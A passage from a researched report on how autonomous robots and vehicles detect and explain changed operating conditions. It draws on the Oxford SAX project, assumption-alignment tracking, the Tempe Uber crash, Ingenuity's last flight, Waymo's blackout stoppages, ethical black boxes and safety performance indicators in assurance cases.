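| Response | Switches localisation from the cameras to radar and slows down | To the driver: it has slowed because of heavy rain and a slippery surface. To a developer or auditor: it has switched to radar because localisation from the camera dropped by 5% |

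The 5% drop comes from a thought experiment. Gadd and colleagues don't define what falls by 5%. It could be the accuracy of the estimated position or the share of images that the vehicle can match to its map. They also give no threshold for switching.

Giving the driver and the auditor different explanations makes sense, but these two explanations are also about different decisions. The driver learns why the vehicle slowed down, and the auditor learns why it changed sensors. An auditor would need both explanations, because the one about sensors doesn't show whether the vehicle slowed because the surface was slippery or because its position estimate was less certain.

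The auditor's explanation is easier to test because it contains a number. Engineers could replay the recorded drive with a drop of 1% and check whether the vehicle still switches. To test the driver's explanation, they could replace the sound of wet ground with the sound of dry ground and check whether the vehicle still slows.

The vehicle also needs a way to detect when its localisation has become worse, because it has no true position to compare with its estimate. Gadd and colleagues planned to predict performance from past experience in the same place, but in the scenario the vehicle has never driven in the area before. They also planned to estimate how confident the vehicle's neural networks should be, and note that standard networks are typically overconfident. In their trials, they recorded the vehicle's true position with a laser surveying instrument that tracks a moving target, but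 a vehicle in service would not have one following it.

### What the project delivered

*Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX)*, a University of York page on the project's results, reports that the team showed scanning radar can rival cameras and lasers in understanding a scene. The team also released data, identified types of explanation and the people who need them, and developed methods for generating explanations. The page lists papers on each strand, including one on detecting out-of-distribution images. It doesn't describe a drive in which a vehicle noticed its cameras failing, switched to radar and explained why. So the project produced many of the parts, but its published results don't show them working together.

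The data may turn out to be its most useful product. The University of York's *Increasing trust in autonomous systems through explainability* reports that the full collection covers 140 hours and more than 3,700 miles of driving, on and off road. Ten of those hours have commentary from an expert driver. Members of the team released radar data separately. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (Barnes, Gadd and colleagues, 2019) covers 280 km of driving in central Oxford, and *OORD* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) covers about 154 km in the Scottish Highlands in extreme weather.

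Researchers have used the commentary data to test explanation software. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes the dataset as 9.5 hours of driving in London, divided into 491 sequences, with a vocabulary of 34 words. An older American dataset uses 1,668 words for its explanations alone. A small vocabulary makes explanations consistent, but it also makes unexpected conditions hard to describe.

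### A driving instructor thinks aloud

In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a good explanation of driving sounds like. They asked an advanced driving instructor to drive the research vehicle around London and describe his thoughts as he went. They analysed three one-hour videos, which contained 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

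The instructor usually began with what he had observed, such as a bus pulling up on the left. He then said what he planned to do, sometimes citing the road rule behind it. Once the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks. When there was a lot to see, he mentioned only what was most relevant. He also made counterfactual comments, for instance that going around the bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle.

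The researchers then built a program that gives explanations in the same order. They labelled video frames with the traffic lights, the most influential road user in each lane, and the car's current and next actions. They trained a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that vote, on 2,755 frames. It predicts whether the car is stopping, moving on or changing lane to the left or right. The program follows the branches that led to the prediction, keeps the most influential conditions and puts them into a sentence. For one stop, the explanation was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" means the car itself.

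The random forest predicted the right action in 75% of the test frames. Always choosing the most common action would have been right about a third of the time. However, the researchers randomly split the frames into training and test sets, so frames from the same manoeuvre could appear in both. Accuracy on a new street might be lower.

Twenty drivers judged the explanations for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of them rated the explanations for stops as correct, but only about two rated those for lane changes to the right as correct. The program's explanation for one lane change to the left was that the car next planned to move right. The program's measure of its own uncertainty was zero, the lowest possible. The researchers noted that the car's lane ran into roadside buildings, but they had not included buildings in the data, so the program could not mention them.

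This study is good evidence about how one expert explains his driving, but weaker evidence about autonomous cars because a person was driving. The program explains the predictions of a model that imitates his actions, and these explanations may not match his reasons or how any driving software makes decisions. Omeiza and colleagues recorded the instructor on London streets, so the study doesn't test whether explanations can show the effect of a change like the rain in the off-road scenario.

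### Checking a robot's assumptions

*Assumption-alignment tracking*, or AAT, connects detection and explanation more directly, because both use the same checks. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Texas A&M introduced it in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022). Their simulated robot has to reach its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera view of a maze.

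The robot's software has a mapper, a route planner and a wheel controller, each of which works properly only if certain assumptions are true. For example, the mapper needs an up-to-date image with little noise, the planner needs other objects to stay still, and the controller needs the robot to go straight when told to. Engineers list these assumptions and write a small program, called a *checker*, for each one they can test. Other checks cover what the software produces, such as whether the map stays consistent from one image to the next.

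The checkers' results alone don't show whether the robot will reach the charger. It therefore compares the present pattern of results with patterns from earlier runs, some of which went badly. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, estimate the total time for the task as

T = t + rη,

where t is the time already used, r is the time the rest of the route should take if every assumption is true, and η is how many times longer than planned the rest of the task took in a similar past situation. Each similar situation gives its own η and therefore its own estimate of T. The probability of success is the share of these estimates that fall within the time limit, with more weight on the closest matches.

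Suppose the parcel robot has been travelling for 20 seconds, the rest of the route should take 40, and the limit is 90. It finds five equally similar past situations, with η values of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, which give estimated totals of 64, 72, 84, 100 and 116 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the robot's estimated probability of success is 60%.

In the charger task, Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes while adding camera noise or distortion and making the wheels slow or biased to one side. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The robot learned from two of the mazes and predicted its success in the other two.

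Cao and colleagues also tested AAT in a simulated grid world and on Sawyer, a real robot arm that had to arrange nine coloured blocks within 300 seconds. They used 30 runs of the arm for training and 30 for testing, and altered the camera settings in 20 of each. In all three tasks, AAT separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. With the arm and in the charger task, the assumption checks separated them much earlier than *progress checks*, which measure quantities such as average speed or the number of blocks already moved.

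### When conditions suddenly change

Cao and colleagues then changed the conditions partway through some runs. These are single examples, but they show where the method can fail.

When the camera in the charger task suddenly became noisy, the checkers detected violations at once, and the prediction based on these violations fell straight away. The prediction based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well.

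In another run, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles when it tried to go straight. The checkers detected this too, but the robot still wrongly predicted that it would reach the charger in time. The wheel bias was about twice as strong as any in the robot's training data, so even the most similar past runs were too different to give an accurate prediction.

In the test with the real arm, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker that should have detected moving objects didn't work properly, so the assumption checks continued to predict success. The progress checks revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds, because few blocks were reaching their places.

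In a fourth example, the lighting around the arm shifted slightly by accident. The change was harmless, but a few checkers reported violations. Others showed that all the blocks were still visible, and the training data included similar cases, so AAT continued to predict success. The arm finished in just under a minute.

The checks also take a lot of work to write. The charger robot needed about 1,100 lines of code to do its task and more than 2,700 to assess itself. Engineers may be able to avoid some of this work, since the sensor checkers alone predicted success in this task nearly as well as all the checkers together. Cao and colleagues don't expect the same subset of checkers to be best for every robot.

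The wheel example suggests that the prediction itself should also be checked. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether AAT's prediction is correct. One feature it uses is the average distance to the nearest training examples, which should be large for a fault unlike any the robot has encountered before.

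### Turning the checks into explanations

A later paper by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, puts the results of the checks into sentences. The robot lists the violated assumptions and gives its probability of success. It then switches a checker's result from "violated" to "satisfied" in the prediction model, recalculates the probability and reports the difference.

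The experiments used a simulated robot that arranges blocks, with 47 runs to train the prediction model and 19 to test it. Given a successful run and a failed one, the model would assign the successful run a higher probability of success about 92% of the time.

In one run, the robot estimated its chance of success at 0.05 and added that it would be 0.75 if an assumption called "setup grippable" were not violated. A few steps later the estimate had risen to 0.75, which the paper attributes to that assumption becoming true. This would confirm the earlier counterfactual, but the explanation printed for the later moment still lists "setup grippable" as violated, so either the list or the paper's account of what changed must be wrong.

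These explanations account for the robot's prediction of success, not for a choice of action such as the swerve in the corridor. An operator learns that the robot is likely to fail because it can't grip the blocks, but not why it chose to move the red block first. To find out whether a changed condition affected that choice, an engineer still has to rerun the choice without the change.

An explanation that switches one checker at a time can also describe a situation that never occurs. In the charger task, for example, camera noise often triggered the wheel checkers too, so an explanation based on perfect wheels and a noisy camera might give a probability for a combination the robot had hardly ever encountered.

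Only Cao and colleagues judged the explanations. They found they could follow what was happening, but they had written the checkers and knew what names like "setup grippable" meant. They say a study with other users should come next.

### One fault behind both

If a monitor misses a change, a person reading the robot's explanations may still notice that something is wrong. The main objection to counting detection and explanation as separate safeguards is that both often depend on the same sensors and software, so a single fault can disable them together (a *common-cause failure*).

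Suppose the parcel robot's camera software hangs and keeps delivering the last image, which shows a bright, empty corridor. A statistical detector correctly scores the image as ordinary. The policy keeps the robot moving, and the explanation is "The path ahead was clear." This explanation is faithful, since the image of a clear path did produce the decision. The detector's result and the explanation are consistent, and a reader has no reason to doubt either.

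Suppose the monitor misses 10 of every 100 changes, and a person reading the explanations would normally notice half of those, leaving 5 unnoticed. If a camera fault causes 8 of the 10 misses and also makes the explanations look normal, the reader would notice only about 1 of the other 2. About 9 changes then go unnoticed, so reading the explanations helps very little.

AAT has this weakness because it builds its explanations from the checkers' results. When the person moved the blocks away from the arm, the checker for moving objects failed. That failure made the prediction wrong, and it would also have left moving objects off an explanation's list of violated assumptions. A shared fault can also cause false alarms. Cao and colleagues observed that camera noise often made the charger robot report problems with its wheels, and an engineer who believed such a report might replace a good motor.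 They call this observation anecdotal and don't report how often it happened.

### What another sensor adds

The usual reply is to give the monitor a source of information that the robot's decisions don't depend on. In the Oxford project, for example, Gadd and colleagues present radar and microphones as a way to validate the established sensors as well as to drive in worse conditions. Barnes and colleagues describe radar as robust to fog, rain, snow and lens flare, which can all interfere with cameras and lidar. Radar should therefore keep working in a storm that obscures the camera's view.

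Even a simple independent measurement can help. If the parcel robot's wheels are turning but its camera image hasn't changed for two seconds, something is wrong with one of them. The charger robot has a checker for the assumption that its camera images are up to date, but the checker works only because somebody anticipated that an image could freeze.

Separate sensors aren't always independent, though. The parcel robot's camera and radar may share a power supply, a clock or a computer, and a knock could move both out of position. They can also share mistakes through training. In one paper on the project's York page, a model for planning routes from radar learned from lidar data. If the lidar data was wrong about some kind of surface, the radar model could have learned the same mistake, even though the two sensors share no hardware.

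A second sensor can check only what it measures, so a radar can confirm where the walls are but not whether the lights are on. When two sensors disagree, the robot also needs a way to decide which one to trust. In the rain scenario it uses the weather service, but that wouldn't help with a wet floor indoors.

Unlike the monitor, the explanation can't rely on a separate sensor. If the robot's policy acted on the camera image, a faithful explanation has to be based on that image, even when the image is wrong. An explanation based on the radar might describe the corridor more accurately, but it wouldn't give the reason for the decision. It therefore seems best to base the explanation on the policy's input, give the monitor a separate sensor, and record both outputs together. A record with "Camera: path clear" next to "Radar: object at 2 metres" would show an engineer which readings to investigate.

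Engineers can measure how independent the monitor and the explanations are by causing faults on purpose. They could freeze the image, smear the lens or shift the clock, then count how often the monitor and a person reading the explanations both miss the problem. Without such a test, multiplying their separate miss rates could make the combination look much safer than it is.

### Is a monitor with a tested fallback enough?

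An engineer could accept everything so far and still conclude that explanation adds little to safety. In the rain scenario, the vehicle is safer because it changes sensors and slows down, and it would be just as safe for the next minute without an explanation. The University of York makes a similar distinction on behalf of the Oxford team, who favour explanation. It says that an autonomous vehicle must identify, assess and mitigate risks to be safe, and that to be accountable it must do so in ways that people understand.

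On this view, engineers would do better to spend their time on the monitor and the fallback than on explanations. They can test a fallback directly by triggering it a thousand times and counting the collisions. They would also avoid false explanations, which can lead people to step in front of the robot or take over from a car that is driving well.

The people who supervise robots need some information, and *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, by Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, points out that they often rely on the system's reports to make decisions. But an alarm that identifies the failed condition may be enough. The message "Camera too dark" helps someone decide whether to fetch a torch, even though it doesn't explain any of the robot's decisions.

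The argument is strongest when engineers can list the likely changes and the fallback is safe wherever the robot may need it. It is weaker when the fallback carries a risk. Suppose 100 parcel robots make a total of 500 emergency stops a day, and somebody trips over a stopped robot once in 10,000 stops, or about once every 20 days. A monitor that counted every stop as a success would give engineers no reason to reduce the stops. If faithful explanations showed that half of them came from reflections in polished floors, engineers could correct the fault and halve the falls.

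Explanation can also reveal a dependence that nobody thought to monitor. The robot that stopped for yellow signs instead of people would have passed any test in which cleaners always brought a sign. No alarm would have sounded, because the corridor hadn't changed. Engineers found the fault by testing the stated reason, and could then retrain the policy and add trials without signs.

In both examples, the improvement comes after somebody tests an explanation and changes the robot. The robot doesn't need to explain itself to people in the corridor. A supporter of the monitor-only view would be partly right to call this ordinary debugging, because engineers with a good decision record could rerun the stops without any stated reason, but the engineers would then be producing the explanation themselves.

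The work from Oxford and Brigham Young measured sensing, predictions of success and people's opinions of explanations. It doesn't settle the dispute because it didn't test whether robots with explanations cause less harm than robots with the same monitor and fallback but no explanations. Until someone makes that comparison, the main argument for explanation as a safety measure is that it helps engineers make corrections between trips. The parcel robot first needs a way to detect water and a fallback that works on a wet floor. Next, it should have a decision record detailed enough to rerun a swerve. A screen that gives reasons to passers-by is a much lower priority.

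## What have failures of deployed robots shown?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and trials in which researchers arranged the fault. Robots working in public or on Mars have also met conditions their designers hadn't planned for. Three such events involved a test car, a helicopter and a fleet of robotaxis. The relevant questions for each are what differed from the assumed conditions, whether the robot detected the difference, what it did, and what investigators could establish from its records. People wrote about these events because something went wrong, so the events can't be used to estimate how often robots fail.

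### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

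The trip was within the limits Uber had set for testing. The road was dry and lit, the car was on a mapped route at no more than 45 mph, and Uber allowed testing at night. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. However, the woman crossed where there was no crosswalk, and the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who did that. A monitor that checked only the operational design domain (ODD) would have raised no alarm. The street hadn't changed. The design's assumption about pedestrians was wrong from the start, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day.

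The car's log shows how the software interpreted what its sensors detected.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
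| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept enough of her earlier positions to predict her path.

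Then, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had reserved hard braking for collisions that braking could still prevent. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

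A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop, but the software registered the emergency too late. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. It was about 107 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her, and about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency.

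The software reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. But its classification had changed at least five times by 2.6 seconds before impact, a sign that it could not interpret what it was detecting. A monitor could have counted those changes, much as Sentinel's fast check measures disagreement between successive plans. Whether that would have helped depends on how often classifications changed on uneventful trips.

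The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably optimistic, but they suggest how much protection a separate safeguard could have added.

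### What the Tempe records settled

Uber gave the investigators its log and, at their request, replayed the sensor data. The Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's motion separately, and their data matched Uber's.

Other records contradicted the operator, who told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system. The tablet's log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. An inward-facing camera showed that she looked down for 5 seconds, starting 6 seconds before impact. Her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

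Because of a slight communication delay, investigators couldn't tell from the log whether the car had begun its slowdown before the operator took the wheel. The video made the road look darker than it was, so it was poor evidence of what the operator could have seen. Police returned at the same time of night and drove the car slowly towards an officer in similar dark clothes. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

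Investigators could therefore learn from the log why the software didn't brake, but not why Uber was testing this design on public roads with so little protection. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators had to examine the company as well as the car to establish those factors.

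The detail in the log was still useful for repairs. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. An engineer who had only the car's speed and position would have had no reason to change how the software handled an object's history.

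### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than 2 kilograms that NASA flew on Mars. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers had planned up to five test flights over flat, pebbly ground. The navigation system estimated the helicopter's velocity by tracking surface features with a camera pointing down. By its final flight, Flight 72 on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity was among steep sand ripples with little for the camera to track. Mars hadn't changed, but the helicopter had flown into terrain unlike the ground its designers had assumed.

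The navigation problem worsened over three flights. SpaceNews reports, from a briefing by the project's engineers, that the navigation system began having difficulty on Flight 70, but its performance stayed within the range seen on earlier flights. On Flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit, and seemed undamaged.

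Ingenuity had detected the problem and used its fallback, an emergency landing. But it needed a good velocity estimate to land gently, and velocity estimation was the function that was failing. The parcel robot has the same difficulty when it has to brake on a wet floor.

Ingenuity's team knew before Flight 72 that the terrain was difficult. A JPL post of 10 January, quoted by Digital Trends, described the sand ripples as a challenge for the navigation system. The helicopter was already among the ripples, so any flight out had to start there. JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) explains that the team planned Flight 72 as a short vertical hop to work out where the helicopter had landed.

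Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered for 4.5 seconds and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. Nobody could have helped in those 12 seconds, because a radio signal takes about nine minutes to travel 100 million miles, the distance that one of the helicopter's pilots mentioned.

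### What investigators could not settle on Mars

Flight data from the Ingenuity helicopter showed when its camera lost track of the surface, but not exactly how the helicopter broke. Live Science's *Ingenuity helicopter's final images reveal fatal rotor damage* reports that data from the moment of landing were lost, and that in January the project manager theorized that the blades had struck the ground.

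By December the engineers had rejected that theory. All four blades had snapped at a weak point about a third of the way from the tip, which suggested that similar loads had bent them. In the scenario JPL considers most likely, the helicopter landed with a high sideways speed on the slope of a ripple and tipped suddenly, which overloaded the spinning blades. Photographs of the ground supported a hard landing, with signs that the helicopter had bounced and ploughed through the sand.

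The engineers were less sure of the order of events. SpaceNews reports that fatigue, or hidden damage from Flight 71, could have broken the blades just before touchdown. If so, the next helicopter might need stronger blades or closer inspection after a hard landing, as well as better navigation. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said the available data fitted several scenarios.

Data can go missing even when the robot's memory survives. Ingenuity's computer, battery and sensors still worked after the crash, and the team could use the helicopter as a weather station. The investigation recommended handling flight data more robustly when something goes wrong, and using navigation that can work over ground with few features.

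### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) reported that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than Waymo could handle them. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area and instructed the cars to pull over and park so it could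 return them to its depots in waves.

In this event the cars detected the changed condition and used a prepared response, but an assumption about the fleet failed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations in its early days and found that they worked in smaller power cuts.

Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally the cars send 5 a minute and get answers almost at once. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. In practice the backlog would level off, because stopped cars don't reach new junctions. A developer who tested one car at one dark signal would not find this problem.

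It resembles a common-cause failure, since one power cut triggers the same fallback in many cars at once. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it may also remove a check. Whether that is safe depends on how often confirmations had stopped cars from making mistakes, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

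It also doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that stopped in traffic. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often cope, but without those figures we can't calculate a success rate. Outsiders can't tell why a particular car stopped, either. A photo caption in the article by Mijares Torres describes the car as unable to detect traffic lights, while Waymo attributes delays to the confirmation requests. Each car's log and the log of its requests could show why it stopped.

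In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. This seems right, because an earthquake could cut the power, block roads and damage the mobile network all at once, and a car might then be unable to send its request at all.

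### The ethical black box

Investigators at Tempe had a detailed log because Uber had recorded one to develop its software. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal data so that investigators could work out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that if a robot has a component that applies ethical rules, the recorder should also store that component's reasoning steps.

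*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The box can store motor commands and actual motor positions, touch and acceleration readings, sound, camera images, Wi-Fi status, and a code and a reason for each decision. Every record has a date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't disturb the robot's behaviour.

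The draft requires only two of the fields for a robot's operational data, the robot's clock time and a checksum (a number for detecting corrupted data). Sensor readings, images, decisions and reasons are optional, so a manufacturer could follow the draft without recording enough for investigators to reconstruct any of the robot's decisions. The draft also has no dedicated field for the options a robot rejected, which Temel's TRACE would store.

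When the box is full, new records replace the oldest. A box with room for 400 records that writes one a second holds less than seven minutes of data. This works for a crash that stops the robot, but if the robot keeps moving and nobody notices an accident for an hour, the records of the accident will have been replaced.

### An imagined accident at home

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical accident of that second kind. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor. The woman's assistance robot should have called for help, but when the paramedics arrive it is wandering around, apparently aimlessly. An inquiry would have to establish what happened, why, and what has to change to prevent it happening again.

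A black box with the optional fields of the later draft could help with each of these. Touch readings and motor positions might show whether the robot knocked the woman over. The decision code could show whether the robot registered her fall. If it did, the Wi-Fi status might show that it had no connection for the call. But the robot would have kept writing new records as it wandered, so a small box might have overwritten the records of the fall before anyone arrived. The box therefore needs enough memory, or a rule that protects the records around a suspected accident.

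This accident is fictional. Winfield and colleagues planned to test their method by staging mock accidents with real robots, in a project called RoboTIPS. Their paper sets out the plan but doesn't report results, so it can't show whether investigators would reach the right cause from the box's data. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project built and tested several model boxes, including one for the small e-puck robot and one for the MiRo robot. Those tests are evidence that developers can build such a box. An exercise could test whether the box helps an inquiry by giving investigators the records of an accident whose cause the organisers know.

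### Who reads the records

Winfield and colleagues also suggest that a robot could use the box to answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that the robot's control system would then have to read from a box that is supposed only to receive data. A separate program that reads a copy of the records would avoid this conflict.

Winfield and Jirotka proposed the box partly to establish accountability and responsibility, which also conflicts with how aviation investigators work. They keep their investigations apart from legal claims and discipline, partly so that people speak openly, and the NTSB doesn't assign fault. A manufacturer that expects its records to be used against it in court has a reason to store as little as the rules allow, and the draft's optional fields would let it store very little.

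A standard box would have helped to different degrees in the three real events. At Tempe, the Volvo's own modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data but nothing about how Uber's software had classified the woman. The investigators depended on Uber for that information, so requiring the box to record the software's decisions would matter most where a company is less willing to share. On Mars, a box would have helped only if it had saved its last records before the power failed or the data were lost.

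In San Francisco, a box in each car could have recorded the request for confirmation and the wait, but the reason for the wait was outside the car, in the queue of requests from the rest of the fleet. An inquiry would therefore have to combine the cars' records with those of the remote staff, and a clock that was a few seconds wrong could make a reply seem to arrive before the request. The draft standard partly addresses this by storing the robot's clock time beside the box's own. The remote staff's system would need to do the same.

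## How does evidence from operation enter an assurance case?

Ingenuity's navigation system had trouble on two flights before the flight that ended its mission. An assurance case for the helicopter would need a claim that it can estimate its velocity over the ground below, and both flights counted against that claim. Such evidence has an effect only if engineers have decided beforehand which claim a measurement bears on and how they will respond to a bad result.

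Evidence from operation usually enters an assurance case through a *safety performance indicator* (SPI), a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a particular claim. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, which can get worse before anyone is hurt, such as the number of objects a robot classifies with low confidence.

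### A truck that drives into snow

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give an example of an argument with SPIs. It concerns automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. Their operational design domain (ODD) includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The designers try to keep the trucks out of heavy snow, but it can start in the middle of a trip. In words, the argument is:

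- Top claim: the truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD.
  - Conditions claim: the truck correctly determines the conditions that its ODD mentions. This has two narrower claims, one about road type and one about snowfall.
  - Exit claim: the truck compares these conditions with the permitted ones and recognises when it has left its ODD.
  - Response claim: when the truck recognises an exit, it carries out its fallback, which the car industry calls a minimal risk manoeuvre.

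Loba and colleagues started from a reusable template that had only the conditions claim and the exit claim, and added the response claim when they applied the template to the trucks. Without the response claim, the argument would look complete even if a truck recognised heavy snow every time and kept driving. The crash at Tempe shows why this claim matters, because Uber's software detected the emergency and then delayed braking for a second. Loba and colleagues say that such an omission is a reason to correct the template as well as the argument for one truck.

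The argument still needs a claim that the fallback itself keeps the risk low. The truck has to pull over in the same heavy snow it was not designed to handle, so the evidence should include trials of the fallback on snowy roads.

The SPI for the snowfall claim is a false-negative rate, the share of heavy snowfalls that the truck fails to detect. Loba and colleagues don't set a threshold, so suppose it is 5%. If the fleet drives into 40 heavy snowfalls in a winter and fails to detect 3, the rate is 7.5%, which violates the SPI. The engineers then look for the cause. They may find that they based the threshold on a poor assumption and need to revise it. If the trucks do miss too much snow, the engineers may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and then revise the argument to match.

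This SPI is hard to measure. A truck that misses a snowfall has no record of missing it, so engineers need another source, such as weather stations or people who check the camera images afterwards. Heavy snow may also be rare, so the measured miss rate can differ from the true rate by chance. If the true rate were 5%, a fleet that encounters 40 snowfalls each winter would miss three or more of them in about a third of winters. A fleet that detects all of 20 snowfalls could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need to detect 59 snowfalls without a miss to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 5%.

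Loba and colleagues suggest another SPI for the response claim, the share of fallbacks that end with the truck in a safe state. This counts only fallbacks that the truck started, so it would leave out a case where the truck recognised the snow and did nothing, which is exactly the failure the response claim rules out. Dividing the number of successful fallbacks by the number of recognised exits would include such cases.

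Engineers have to plan these measurements early, because a truck without a suitable log can't supply them later. Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the argument and the vehicle together from the start. Engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have.

### What a decision explanation can support

The argument about the trucks has no claims about explanations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes causal and explanatory arguments among its argument types but focuses on generative AI. Engineers who want to use explanations in a robot's assurance case therefore have to work out the claims themselves.

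Suppose a truck pulls over and sends its operator the message "Heavy snow". The message can help engineers judge whether their trial results will hold on other roads. For example, a truck that had learned in its winter trials to respond to a snowplough's flashing lights, as the parcel robot responded to yellow signs, would keep driving through heavy snow on a road without a plough. The message doesn't show that the truck is safe, since a truck can give a correct reason and still crash.

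The table gives four claims that engineers could add, with the evidence and a possible SPI for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Snow triggers the fallback, not something that often accompanies snow | Replays of recorded stops with the snow removed, and with other things removed | Share of sampled stops where removing the snow makes no difference |
| The message names the real cause | The same replays, compared with the message | Share of sampled messages that name a wrong cause |
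| Engineers can repeat a decision from its record | Reruns of randomly chosen decisions, including some from trips with faults | Share of reruns that fail or give a different decision |
| Operators respond correctly to the message | Trials in which the truck is sometimes wrong | Shares of correct fallbacks that operators override and of wrong ones they accept |

The first claim is about the truck and belongs under the snowfall claim. The second is about the message, and it can be false when the first is true. For example, the truck may respond correctly to snow while a separate program reports that it stopped for fog. That would mislead an investigator but would not make the fallback less safe.

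Engineers need to repeat the replays after every software update and choose the stops at random. If they replay only the stops that somebody complained about, the SPI will measure how often the explanations are wrong in unusual cases rather than overall.

### Turning counts into confidence

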